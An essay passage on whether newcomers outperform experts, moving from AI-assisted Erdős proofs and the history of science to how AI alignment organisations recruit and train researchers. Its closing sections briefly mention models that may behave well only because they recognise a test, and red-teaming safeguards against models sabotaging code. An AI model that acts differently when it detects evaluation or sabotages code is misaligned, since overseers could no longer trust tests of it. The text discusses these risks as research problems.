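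The process can also run upwards from 1, multiplying at each step. The chance that it passes through a large number n is then close to 1/(n log n), which is what n contributes to the score. Each number in the chain divides the next, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances for all the members of the set therefore add up to at most 1, and the score of a set of large numbers can't be much higher than 1.

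The model supplied the first proof. Price chose the problem and ran the prompt, though he had told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. Barreto recognised that the result was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor", and he and Tao shortened it to bring out the main idea. Alexeev and colleagues extended the method to other conjectures, some with more help from the models, and wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves.

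The result fits Kuhn's account of why newcomers see what experts miss. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves, and that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". But it was the model's output that avoided the wrong turn. Price's ignorance helped mainly because he had no reason to avoid the problem. The pair had also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier.

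Some people who used AI on Erdős problems were closer to the field. Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) describes Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science who used Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to problem 659. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that AI tools had helped with about 100 of the problems by February 2026, though at first they mostly found existing solutions.

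### When the models don't need an amateur

Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though the AI companies had more advanced ones. But on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a much more important problem about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

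Companies could also automate much of what the amateurs did. Price would ask one chatbot for a solution, give the answer to a fresh one to check, and repeat until the errors seemed to be gone. Companies have built software that runs similar loops on hundreds of problems. Google DeepMind reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems its model had attempted, or roughly 9%. Nobody recorded how many problems human amateurs tried, so their success rate is unknown, as is Price and Barreto's.

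These rates depend heavily on which problems the companies choose. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Bloom picked 68 of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five AI systems solved two (3%), and the others solved none. By then, months of attempts had removed many of the easier problems, so an amateur who starts now with a public model will find fewer that it can solve.

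Professional mathematicians have produced most of the largest results. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

AI has made it easier for an amateur to show that a proof is right. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that trust in mathematics is moving from the referee to Lean. With a Lean proof from Royen in 2014, Klartag would not have needed to find the time to check the work himself. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, and Liu notes that experts disputed whether it did for one of OpenAI's results on fluid flow.

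Few of the AI-written papers that Bloom now sees come with that assurance. People without much mathematical background post papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model has written and checked, and he says no human has read them or will. Tao says that in several cases the person submitting a proof to the Erdős site has admitted they were not qualified to vouch for it. He expects proofs to pile up faster than mathematicians can digest them. Liu ranks the people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others above those who used the tools to find it.

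That ranking favours people with training. Van Doorn says that the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI, but that the proofs he eventually writes are simpler and more general than the model's. Writing such proofs takes a good deal of mathematical knowledge, and Price couldn't do it without help. Some professionals have lost interest in the problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because "once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore".

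## Does the outsider advantage depend on how mature a field is?

The outsider advantage may depend on a field's maturity, but there is little support for the usual claim that newcomers do best while a field is young. In the early years of bacteriology, middle-aged scientists made more than their share of the discoveries. When some areas of mathematics suddenly sped up around 1990, specialists in those areas did better than people with broader interests. Nobody seems to have measured how newcomers do in preparadigmatic fields, which have no agreed standards and are where advocates of newcomers expect them to matter most.

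Newcomers may have an advantage in a young field because there is less to learn and no method has proved itself, so a strange method may be as good a bet as a familiar one. Kuhn's argument that newcomers are less attached to failing rules applies best to fields old enough to have rules. But newcomers may struggle in a field without agreed standards, because they have no accepted way to show that an idea is good.

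A field can be immature because it is young, because it is changing fast or because it lacks agreed standards, and these don't always go together. William Gilbert wrote about electrical attraction in 1600, but researchers still disagreed about the basics in the 1740s. Mathematics is one of the oldest subjects and has firm standards of proof, yet parts of it changed quickly in the 1990s. Covid-19 research didn't exist before 2020, but the people who rushed into it mostly used the established methods of virology and epidemiology.

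### Everyone in a new field comes from somewhere else

When Benjamin Franklin took up electricity, no training in electrical research existed, so everyone in the field was an outsider in the sense of having trained in another subject. Franklin was a printer who started at about 40, and within a few years his theory had won over most of the field. Stephen Gray, who discovered that electricity can travel along a thread, was a dyer. Charles du Fay, who distinguished two kinds of electricity, had been an army officer. Jean-Antoine Nollet, Franklin's main opponent, had studied theology. Franklin's success is therefore not evidence that outsiders had an advantage, because the people whose ideas failed were outsiders too.

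The same problem can make outsiders seem to matter less as a field ages. Suppose a new field starts with 40 migrants and attracts 10 more each year. After five years it begins to produce 20 graduates of its own each year, and nobody leaves. If everyone is equally likely to make a breakthrough, migrants make all of them in the first five years. By year 15 there are 190 migrants and 200 home-grown researchers, so the migrants' share has fallen to 49%. A historian could easily conclude that outsiders are most valuable at the start, although migrants were never more likely than anyone else to make a breakthrough.

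Comparing people by how long they have worked in the field avoids this problem. Franklin's success still counts as a newcomer's by that measure, since Nollet had been studying electricity for more than ten years when Franklin began. But this compares only two people, and Kuhn chose the episode because it ended in a paradigm.

### Do young scientists do better in new fields?

*An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields* (Wray, 2004) tested whether new specialties give young scientists better opportunities than established specialties do. Wray examined a series of significant discoveries from the first 22 years of bacteriology and found that middle-aged scientists, not young ones, had made a disproportionate number of them. He attributes this, much as he did for Kuhn's revolutionaries, to the contacts and resources that scientists gain as they move to the centre of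 a research community.

Robert Koch's career partly fits this. He was 32 when he published his work on anthrax, 38 when he announced the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and 40 when he identified the cause of cholera. He made the two later discoveries after leaving his country practice for a government laboratory in Berlin. Even the anthrax work needed a well-placed supporter, the botanist Ferdinand Cohn, who published it in his own journal.

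Wray's result is evidence against an advantage for young scientists, but not against one for newcomers. A 40-year-old bacteriologist in the field's first years must have trained in something else, so many of the middle-aged discoverers were probably newcomers. Others may have joined young and grown older with the field, since someone who joined at 25 would be 36 eleven years later. Age alone doesn't show which discoverers were newcomers, and the result covers only bacteriology.

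A survey of a different field found more young people among the early entrants. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed researchers working on neural networks, which are computing systems inspired by the brain that learn from data. The field began in the 1940s but stayed small after leading AI researchers argued that the perceptron, its best-known early system, was fundamentally flawed. Interest revived in the 1980s. Rappa and Debackere received 720 replies and classed the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers. Among the 377 university researchers they analysed, nearly 70% of the pioneers had entered the field as students, compared with about 54% of later entrants.

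Rappa and Debackere warn that this could be a distortion. Pioneers who entered after finishing their degrees were about ten years older than those who entered as students, so more of them may have retired before the 1990 survey. If 54% of the pioneers had really been students, half of the older ones would have to be missing from the survey to produce the 70%. Retirement alone seems unlikely to explain that many, since someone who entered in 1965 at 34 was only 59 in 1990, but some may have changed fields.

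The pioneers' motives don't point to youth as the cause. Compared with people who joined the field later, the pioneers cared more about the subject's intellectual appeal and less about funding or the opinions of leading researchers. But pioneers who joined as students gave much the same reasons as those who were further into their careers. Joining a field early is also different from making a breakthrough in it. John Hopfield was 48 when he published the 1982 paper that helped to revive the field.

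### The physicists who went into biology

Molecular biology is the standard example of a field that outsiders founded. Dietrich and Harman, for instance, write that an influx of physicists did much to stimulate the molecular revolution. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, disputes the idea that most of the founders trained as physicists, and gives the backgrounds of eleven of them:

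| Training | Founders |
|---|---|
| Physics | Francis Crick, Max Delbrück, Maurice Wilkins |
| Physics and chemistry | William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin, Linus Pauling |
| Chemistry | Max Perutz |
| Medicine | Salvador Luria |
| Biology | François Jacob, Jacques Monod, James Watson |

Physics is well represented among the eleven, but only three had trained in physics alone. Olby adds that only the physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence.

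Delbrück is the best example. The physicist Niels Bohr had suggested in a lecture that life might not reduce to ordinary physics, and Delbrück hoped that biology would produce paradoxes like the ones that had led to quantum mechanics. It didn't, and Olby thinks that few of the other founders shared the hope. In 1935 Delbrück published a study with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the biophysicist Karl Zimmer that used X-ray damage to infer what genes might be like. In the late 1930s he turned to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Emory Ellis, a biochemist in California who was already growing phages, taught him how to do it. They counted phages using Félix d'Herelle's method, in which each virus leaves a visible hole in a layer of bacteria.

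Delbrück brought mathematics and a taste for the simplest possible system. In 1943 he and Luria, an Italian doctor, asked whether the few bacteria that survive phages, the viruses that infect them, become resistant because of the virus or had already mutated by chance. Luria proposed growing many small cultures separately and then exposing each to the virus. If the virus caused the resistance, every culture should have a similar number of survivors. If mutations arose earlier, the numbers should vary enormously, because a mutant that appears five generations before the end leaves 32 descendants and one that appears in the last generation leaves only itself. The numbers did vary enormously, which supported earlier mutation. Delbrück worked out the mathematics, which also let them estimate the mutation rate.

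In 1944 Delbrück also persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven viruses, grown on the same strain of bacteria, so that they could compare results from different laboratories. From 1945 his circle, which became known as the phage group, taught its methods at a summer course. According to Blue Skies Bench Space, almost every line of American molecular biologists goes back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey.

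In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group as a model of how a specialty forms, following its growth from a few collaborators into part of molecular biology. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises this kind of account. A coherent group succeeds if it has a research programme, and its students then build careers and carry the approach to other institutions. Most groups fail. On this account, Delbrück's background mattered less than his ability to recruit and train people. Watson took his doctorate under Luria and so trained in the new field, which means he was not an outsider to it.

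Some of the most important discoveries came from people who were neither young nor new to their field, the two traits in Kuhn's phrase. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA could pass a heritable trait from dead bacteria to living ones. Avery was 66 and had studied the same kind of bacterium for about thirty years.

Many chemists had thought DNA too repetitive to carry heredity, because they believed its four building blocks occurred in equal amounts in a repeating order. If the blocks can occur in any order, a chain of 20 has more than a trillion possible sequences. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff took Avery's result seriously, measured the blocks in DNA from several organisms and found in 1949 that the amounts were far from equal. Watson and Crick used his figures and Franklin's X-ray photographs to work out the double helix in 1953.

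Olby also credits biochemists with the methods for separating molecules, following them with radioactive tracers and determining the order of their parts. Some biochemists resented how little recognition they got, and one called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence".

Physicists' outside perspective helped in some places and misled in others. In 1953 Watson and Crick wondered whether DNA could copy itself without enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, an idea that Olby says no biochemist would have entertained. Most biochemists were also mistaken, preferring the theory that a set of enzymes determined the order of the parts in a protein and rejecting the correct idea that the cell copies the order from a template. But three of the people who established the modern theory, Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik, had started on the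 enzyme side.

Genetics and biochemistry already had well-tested methods in the 1930s, and the new field lay between them. Olby doubts that the change was a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because most researchers before and after it looked for the same kind of chemical and physical explanation. So the physicists' success is evidence about a young field that could borrow its standards from older ones.

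### When a field speeds up

Historical cases can't easily show whether a field's pace affects who does well, because good researchers also speed their fields up. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, found an outside event that accelerated some areas of mathematics. The collapse of the Soviet system around 1989 gave foreigners access to excellent work by Soviet mathematicians that the authorities had mostly kept from them. For example, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had spent 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in the United States who might help. A Soviet visitor told him that mathematicians in the visitor's country had done a lot of work on such problems.

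Soviet strength varied by area. It was greatest in integral equations and Fourier analysis, so Western specialists in those areas suddenly had far more new results to use. Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, all with at least four papers before the collapse. They measured each person's breadth as

1 − √(sum of squared shares)

where the shares are the fractions of a person's papers in each of 33 areas. Someone who published in one area scores 0. Someone who divided her papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29. Specialists were people who scored 0, and generalists were the top 10%, who scored above 0.29.

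They measured output by counting each paper as one plus its number of citations by 2014. The table combines their estimates for the years after the collapse, adjusted for each group's earlier output, with generalists in the less affected areas set at 100.

| | Less affected areas | Most affected areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Generalists did better than specialists in slower-moving areas but worse in faster-moving ones. The pattern was similar for papers in the top 5% by citations. The specialists' lead in the fast areas came more from generalists' losses than from specialists' gains. Teodoridis and colleagues think the two groups were competing for attention and partners. Generalists in the fast areas had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists elsewhere, after the same kind of adjustment. Job competition from Soviet emigrants doesn't seem to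 explain the result, because it also held in Japan, where there is no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

Part of the gap may come from how they classified people. A specialist in integral equations works entirely in the most affected area. A generalist who splits her papers evenly between integral equations and a little-affected area also counts as highly exposed, although only half her work could benefit. This could exaggerate the specialists' advantage in the fast areas, but it wouldn't explain why the generalists there fell so far behind generalists elsewhere.

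The generalists were all established mathematicians who published in several areas of theoretical mathematics, so they were not strictly outsiders. If even they fell behind when the pace rose, a physicist new to mathematics would probably find it harder still. But recent training may help people keep up. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Esposito defined a fast-moving field as one whose patents cited more recent work than those of the typical field. Losing an early-career colleague hurt inventors more in those fields. A new graduate has just spent years learning the latest work in one area, whereas someone who changes fields has to catch up. The young physicists who created quantum mechanics had the same advantage as new graduates.

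Teodoridis and colleagues limit their conclusion to fields whose foundations are stable. They suggest that in a scientific revolution, specialists' methods may stop working, leaving specialists no better off than generalists. Their study can't test this, because the Soviet results added to mathematics without changing what counted as a proof.

### Does changing fields get harder as fields mature?

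The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured has grown over the decades, perhaps because fields become harder to enter as they mature. But researchers now also publish far more papers, work in larger teams and compete for readers in a much more crowded literature, and any of these changes could make it harder for a newcomer's work to get noticed. A better test would compare fields of different ages in the same year. If maturity is the cause, a researcher who moved into a field founded in 1980 should face a smaller penalty in 2010 than one who moved into a field founded in 1880. The penalty appeared in almost every field, so it probably exists in young fields too, though it might be smaller there.

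Research on Covid-19 comes closer to testing the effect of newness. The penalty was less consistent across fields for Covid papers than for other research that year, which is weak evidence that newness narrows the gap. Researchers who already knew about coronaviruses or epidemics had a head start, because most of the relevant knowledge predated the disease. Epidemiologists, for example, had been modelling outbreaks with equations since the 1920s.

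### Fields without agreed standards

None of this evidence comes from a field whose members disagree about what counts as an answer. Bacteriology was young, but its researchers soon agreed on how to show that a microbe causes a disease. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Neural network research comes closest, because many computer scientists doubted that the subject was worth pursuing. But Rappa and Debackere recorded who joined early, not whose ideas succeeded.

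Outsiders may be most useful in such a field when they bring a standard that others can adopt, as Delbrück did with his choice of seven viruses and Wundt did with his psychology laboratory. The field may reject the standard, as most biologists rejected Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematics. It may also adopt a standard that is wrong for the subject, in which case researchers may agree on methods that produce answers that aren't worth having.

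To find out whether newcomers do better in fields that have not yet agreed on a basic theory, a researcher would need to list everyone working in several such fields at a given date, record how long each person had been there, and see whose ideas the field later adopted. She would have to choose the fields without knowing how they turned out. Historians call eighteenth-century electricity preparadigmatic because Franklin's theory came next, and they pay much less attention to subjects that never reached agreement, though newcomers presumably tried to settle those too.

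## What does the evidence imply for staffing AI alignment?

The evidence favours bringing outsiders into alignment when they have a method that suits a problem somebody has already described, and when other people can check the result. It gives much less support to hiring people from distant fields in the hope that they will rethink the whole subject. Nobody seems to have compared how alignment researchers from different backgrounds perform, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, some of which resemble alignment more than others.

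### The two positions

According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, alignment researchers work mainly on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Some researchers examine the inside of neural networks to work out how they produce their answers. Others test models for deceptive behaviour, look for better ways to supervise them, or prove theorems about simplified versions of the problem. Much of this work involves running experiments on language models, though some of the theory needs little more than mathematics.

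People who want to recruit from other disciplines often argue that alignment is preparadigmatic, a term that John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, uses. Adam Shimi took a similar view of recruitment in 2022, when he ran the Refine programme at Conjecture, an AI company in London. He thought the field had too few approaches, so he looked for people who would develop "their own radically different agendas" instead of joining existing ones. Geoffrey Irving's argument at UK AISI leads to similar advice without relying on Kuhn's idea of paradigms. It starts from how few person-years the field has had and how few approaches they went into.

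Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, took the opposite position in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expected alignment to go the same way, so he was sceptical of the mathematical approach of Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team. Employers' preferences have mostly matched Aschenbrenner's view. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) and found high demand at the big AI labs for experienced experimenters with a machine learning background.

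*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to calling the field "preparadigmatic" because the word implies that a paradigm will eventually arrive. The essay argues that alignment doesn't follow the standard scientific method, so researchers may go on disagreeing about which approaches could work unless they deliberately build a consensus. Other critics in the field say that Kuhn wrote about sciences that try to explain nature, while alignment researchers are trying to build something, and that the Apollo programme is a better comparison.

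Settling whether alignment is preparadigmatic or more like Apollo would help less with recruitment than either side tends to assume. Nobody has measured how newcomers perform in preparadigmatic fields, so outsiders might not do better in alignment even if it is one. If it is more like Apollo, it may still need many disciplines, as Apollo did.

### How many alignment researchers are there?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety, a slightly broader category than alignment, and about 500 on related work such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, and then made an intuitive guess. A reader pointed out that his newer count gave higher figures for past years than his earlier one had, which suggests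 that the true total today could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate, with 900 to 1,200 people in technical safety.

The total also depends on which jobs count as safety work. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, put the number of safety staff at four AI companies at about 373, including about 200 at OpenAI. McAleese counted 15 at OpenAI, but he included only teams that work full-time on technical safety research, while Olson probably included many other safety jobs.

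There is much less information about what these people studied. McAleese classes only two of his 70 technical organisations as interdisciplinary, with about ten people between them, but an economist or a physicist could be working at any of the others. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives applicants' degree levels, which don't show what subjects they studied. Of the 1,296 applicants to the ninth cohort, 28% had doctorates, 36% had master's degrees and 35% had bachelor's degrees. The doctoral share for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, is only 8%, but the published shares for that cohort add up to 75%, so much of the fall may come from missing data.

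### Programmes that looked for new people

Refine recruited five people for three months in 2022. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five on its main goal. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment. Shimi cancelled further cohorts and came to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve the problem.

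He was happier with other results. Several alignment researchers told him that the five participants understood the problem deeply by the end, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

Refine is weak evidence about outsiders. Shimi advertised on websites and in online groups used by people already interested in AI risk, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that he was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. Some participants already worked on alignment. The sample is also tiny. Even if one in ten such people would develop a radically new approach, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time.

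PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has recruited from much more distant fields. Its first summer fellowship, also in 2022, paired 20 fellows with 14 mentors for 12 weeks. PIBBSS reports that about five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Shimi noted that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

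After its 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that more senior fellows had produced more sophisticated and complete research. This suggests that experience in another field helps, but PIBBSS was comparing one year's fellows with another's. It had also begun to concentrate on more concrete research directions, and its mentors and projects probably changed too.

MATS is much larger, having trained 446 fellows by early 2026. It says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. These figures don't show how much the programme helped, because MATS picks people who already want to do this work and there is no comparison group. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and around 120 got offers.

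MATS says it wants people from a wide range of backgrounds, but its scoring favours those with experience close to the job. For one cohort's experimental track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. A language model graded the applications. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), the research score was multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.6 if it was distant.

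If two applicants each score 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience gets 7.5 overall and the one from a distant field gets 5.9. Even a perfect research score would raise the second applicant only to 6.5. The discount may be sensible, but it means we can learn little from MATS's results about people from distant fields.

The Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant programme, tried more deliberately to reach them. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is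 working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. This could make the behaviour of trained models easier to predict.

Other grants went to people already working in AI. A team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, and two fellows of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, were among four Canadian AI researchers with funded projects (Amii, 2026). UK AISI made the awards in February 2026, so it is too early to compare the economists' results with the AI researchers'. UK AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

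### Hiring one outsider

An organisation with one post to fill needs to know how well a typical outsider would do in it. The best evidence is the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found. Researchers who turned to sources unfamiliar to them wrote fewer highly cited papers, including fewer of the most cited. This counts against choosing someone from a distant field on the theory that she will probably do worse but has a better chance of doing exceptional work.

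The evidence from Hill and colleagues applies only moderately well to alignment. They studied individual researchers who already had a publication record, as most candidates for a research job do. But their measure worked badly in parts of computer science that rely on conference papers, as much alignment research does. An employer may also care more about whether the work makes a particular system safer than about citations.

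The penalty would apply to machine-learning researchers who move into alignment as well, though most of them would have less unfamiliar reading to do.

Shi and Evans found that scientists do well when they publish for a distant audience. This suggests that a better way to choose outsiders is to hire them for a method they already know well, as Bergemann, Morris and Silverstein all seem to have done before moving fields. Someone inside the organisation still has to see that the method might apply, and a wrong guess costs the organisation a salary.

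Outsiders may also have trouble getting hired. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They trusted an endorsement from a colleague they knew, or experience of working with a candidate, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A philosopher of science with an excellent record probably has nobody in alignment to vouch for her. These employers were also short of time and had too few senior people to supervise anyone who needed help, so they couldn't risk a bad hire.

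In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and policy called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Not all of them wanted research jobs, and people who found the move easy may have been less likely to give an interview.

### Funding many small attempts

A funder can accept a low success rate if it pays for enough attempts. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants had a 1% chance of leading to an important new approach, there would be a 45% chance that at least one did. Five people with the same individual odds would together have a 5% chance, which is one reason not to judge the idea behind Refine by its result.

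The InnoCentive contests are the usual evidence for this strategy, but they are a poor model for a grant programme. InnoCentive's firms paid fairly small prizes, and only for solutions that worked. UK AISI awarded roughly £450,000 per project on average and had to choose projects before anyone had done the research, so it had to be good at judging proposals, whereas the firms only had to recognise a working solution.

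The medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues is closer to what UK AISI did. Its reviewers were harsher on proposals near their own speciality, which might help outsiders if alignment specialists judge the applications. But those reviewers didn't see applicants' names, while UK AISI assessed each team's capability along with the proposal's relevance, feasibility and originality. A team that has never worked on AI could easily lose points on capability.

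Small prizes for finished work would be closer to InnoCentive and much cheaper. They would suit only problems with a clear answer, and would probably attract people who could afford to work for weeks without pay.

### Mixing newcomers with specialists

An outsider doesn't need to know everything about alignment if she works with an expert. Studies of teams give this some support. In biomedicine, pairs made up of a beginner and a more experienced colleague were the quickest to take up new ideas. But the beginners had mostly trained in biomedicine, so this is better evidence for pairing a machine-learning student with a senior researcher than for pairing a biologist with one.

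The histories of outsiders in biology match better, because people such as Norbert Wiener did cross over from other fields and work closely with insiders. But a few biographies can't show how often such partnerships succeed.

Alignment programmes have differed in how much they pair people with a mentor or sponsor. The Alignment Project asked shortlisted applicants to spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Each MATS cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Refine gave its participants feedback but didn't match each of them with a mentor, because Shimi wanted them to find their own directions.

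Mentoring has two drawbacks. It takes up senior researchers' time, which Teichman's interviewees described as a major bottleneck, so a mentor who takes on a biologist may have to turn away a machine-learning graduate. Also, a newcomer who spends three months on her mentor's project may end up thinking much as her mentor does. That is fine if the field needs more people on its current approaches, but it could defeat the purpose of recruiting someone for her different perspective. One compromise would be to let the newcomer choose the question and have the specialist test whether her answer applies to real AI systems.

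### Training people before judging them

If outsiders do badly at first because they lack knowledge, an employer who judges them in their first month will reject some who would have done well after a year. The most direct evidence on how hard it is to judge people early comes from MATS, which compared the applications of fellows in three cohorts with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS (2026) also found that a standard coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how mentors rated them.

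These figures understate how informative applications are, because only people who were admitted have ratings. An application process that keeps out the weakest candidates will seem to predict little among the rest. Each cohort's analysis also covers fewer than 70 people. The figures are still a reason to be cautious about rejecting an applicant on paper because her research was in another subject.

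MATS could fairly easily test its practice of giving less weight to experience in distant fields. It could admit a few applicants it would otherwise have rejected only because of that practice, and see whether their mentors rate them lower than other fellows.

Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some thought that three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates. A four-week trial is likely to favour people who already know machine learning, since a chemist might spend most of the month learning to run the experiments. Shimi concluded that Refine should have started with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it, which would have left more time for the participants' own ideas.

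More training may not fully close the gap. People who started PhDs in a new discipline were less likely to graduate than their classmates, even though a PhD gave them more time to learn than any alignment fellowship would. But these students had at most one earlier degree or career to draw on, so the result is less relevant to professors who bring their own methods. PIBBSS's better results with senior fellows may reflect this difference.

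In the alumni survey that MATS (2026) analysed, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with giving them professional connections. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. But if the answers are roughly right, training also gives outsiders a name on their CVs that employers recognise and someone to vouch for them.

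### Which tasks have an answer that people can check?

The case for open recruitment is strongest where others can judge a stranger's work without knowing who did it. Some alignment tasks come close to this. If a team builds a safeguard to stop a model from sabotaging the code it writes, other people can try to get sabotage past it, and a success is easy to recognise. Similarly, a computer can check a mathematician's proof of a theorem in learning theory. For these tasks, the evidence from contests and from amateur mathematicians is fairly relevant, and credentials should matter little.

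It is much harder to check whether a model would refrain from harmful actions if nobody were watching. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, which is why the ELLIS Institute's project matters. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on stronger ones. An outsider with a proposal for such a problem can't simply show that it works. Other researchers have to judge her reasoning, and they already disagree about which approaches are promising.

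Even a clear test can mislead. A safeguard may survive only because the people who tried to beat it lacked skill, and a theorem may concern a model too simplified for the result to apply to real systems.

The antibody-sequencing contest suggests that alignment specialists could get help from thousands of people without training any of them, by rewriting parts of their own work for people who know nothing about alignment, as the organisers did with the biology. This use of specialists' time gets less attention than mentoring. It would work only for the parts that can be rewritten this way, and many of the important ones may not be among them.

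### What changes when AI does part of the research?

AI systems could make it easier for outsiders to contribute by doing work that used to require years of practice in machine learning. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that coding agents reduce the engineering skill needed for AI research. For example, a philosopher with an idea for an experiment may now be able to run it without an engineer.

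Teichman's interviewees were less sure that the barrier was falling overall. Some teams at the leading AI companies told him that the way they work had completely changed in three years and that agents now write whole features. But senior engineers used these tools far better than junior ones, because they noticed badly designed code that juniors often accepted. The interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years and more for judgement about which research to pursue. Most technical organisations still preferred people who could quickly run experiments on existing lines of research, but a majority expected people who create new lines to become more valuable within two years. The interviews took place in late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so these changes may come sooner than the interviewees expected.

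These accounts are compatible if AI helps people produce work more than it helps them judge it. Liam Price couldn't verify the Erdős proof a model gave him, but this didn't matter much, because mathematicians could. An outsider who asks a model for an experiment on deceptive behaviour is in a weaker position, since the code may run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, and she may not know enough to notice.

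AI may also make outsiders' usual contribution less valuable. Firms that posted problems on InnoCentive often needed a method already common in another field, and a firm with the same toxicology puzzle today could ask a model trained on the protein crystallography literature. If models become good at finding such connections, alignment teams will have less need to hire a physicist or an economist just to learn what physics or economics has to offer. They might still want one who can recognise when a model has misapplied her field's methods, which takes as much training as before.
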